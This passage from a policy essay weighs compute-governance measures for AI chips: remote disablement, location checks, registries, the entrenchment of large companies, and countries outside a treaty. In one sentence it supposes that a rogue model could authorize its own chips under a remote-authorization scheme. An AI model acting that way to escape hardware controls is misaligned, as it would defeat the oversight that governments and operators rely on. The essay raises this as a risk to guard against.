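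A related worry, for which there is already evidence, is that the controls would entrench the largest companies. Nvidia's location requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, and the November rule on remote access exempts qualifying American companies from some of its license requirements. Even the exemption that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for companies with a strong compliance record would favor established ones, because a new company has no record.

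Supporters could reply that rules should depend on how much capacity a company has, not on its nationality or reputation. The treaty could also let a small company keep ownership of its chips, and keep its customers, while the machines sat in a monitored building. But the company would depend on whoever ran the building, and if that were a hyperscaler, it would be paying rent to a competitor. An independent or public operator would be a better choice.

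Some concentration might help, since large companies are probably harder to break into. But if a system can disable chips remotely, anyone who stole its keys could shut down a large part of the world's computing, and a rogue model might be able to authorize its own chips. These risks are a good reason to try location checks and registries before remote authorization.

Countries that don't take part are the hardest problem. A country with 1% of the chips at the end of 2025 would have 200,000 H100e, 20 times METR's benchmark. If buyers can get untracked chips from Huawei, American companies will also press for weaker rules. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if foreign competition becomes too strong.

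Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals have cooperated on dangerous materials before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither side wanted them in unpredictable hands. Similarly, a rogue model would also threaten the country that hosted it. That gives China a reason to monitor its own data centers even without a treaty, though not necessarily to let foreign inspectors in.
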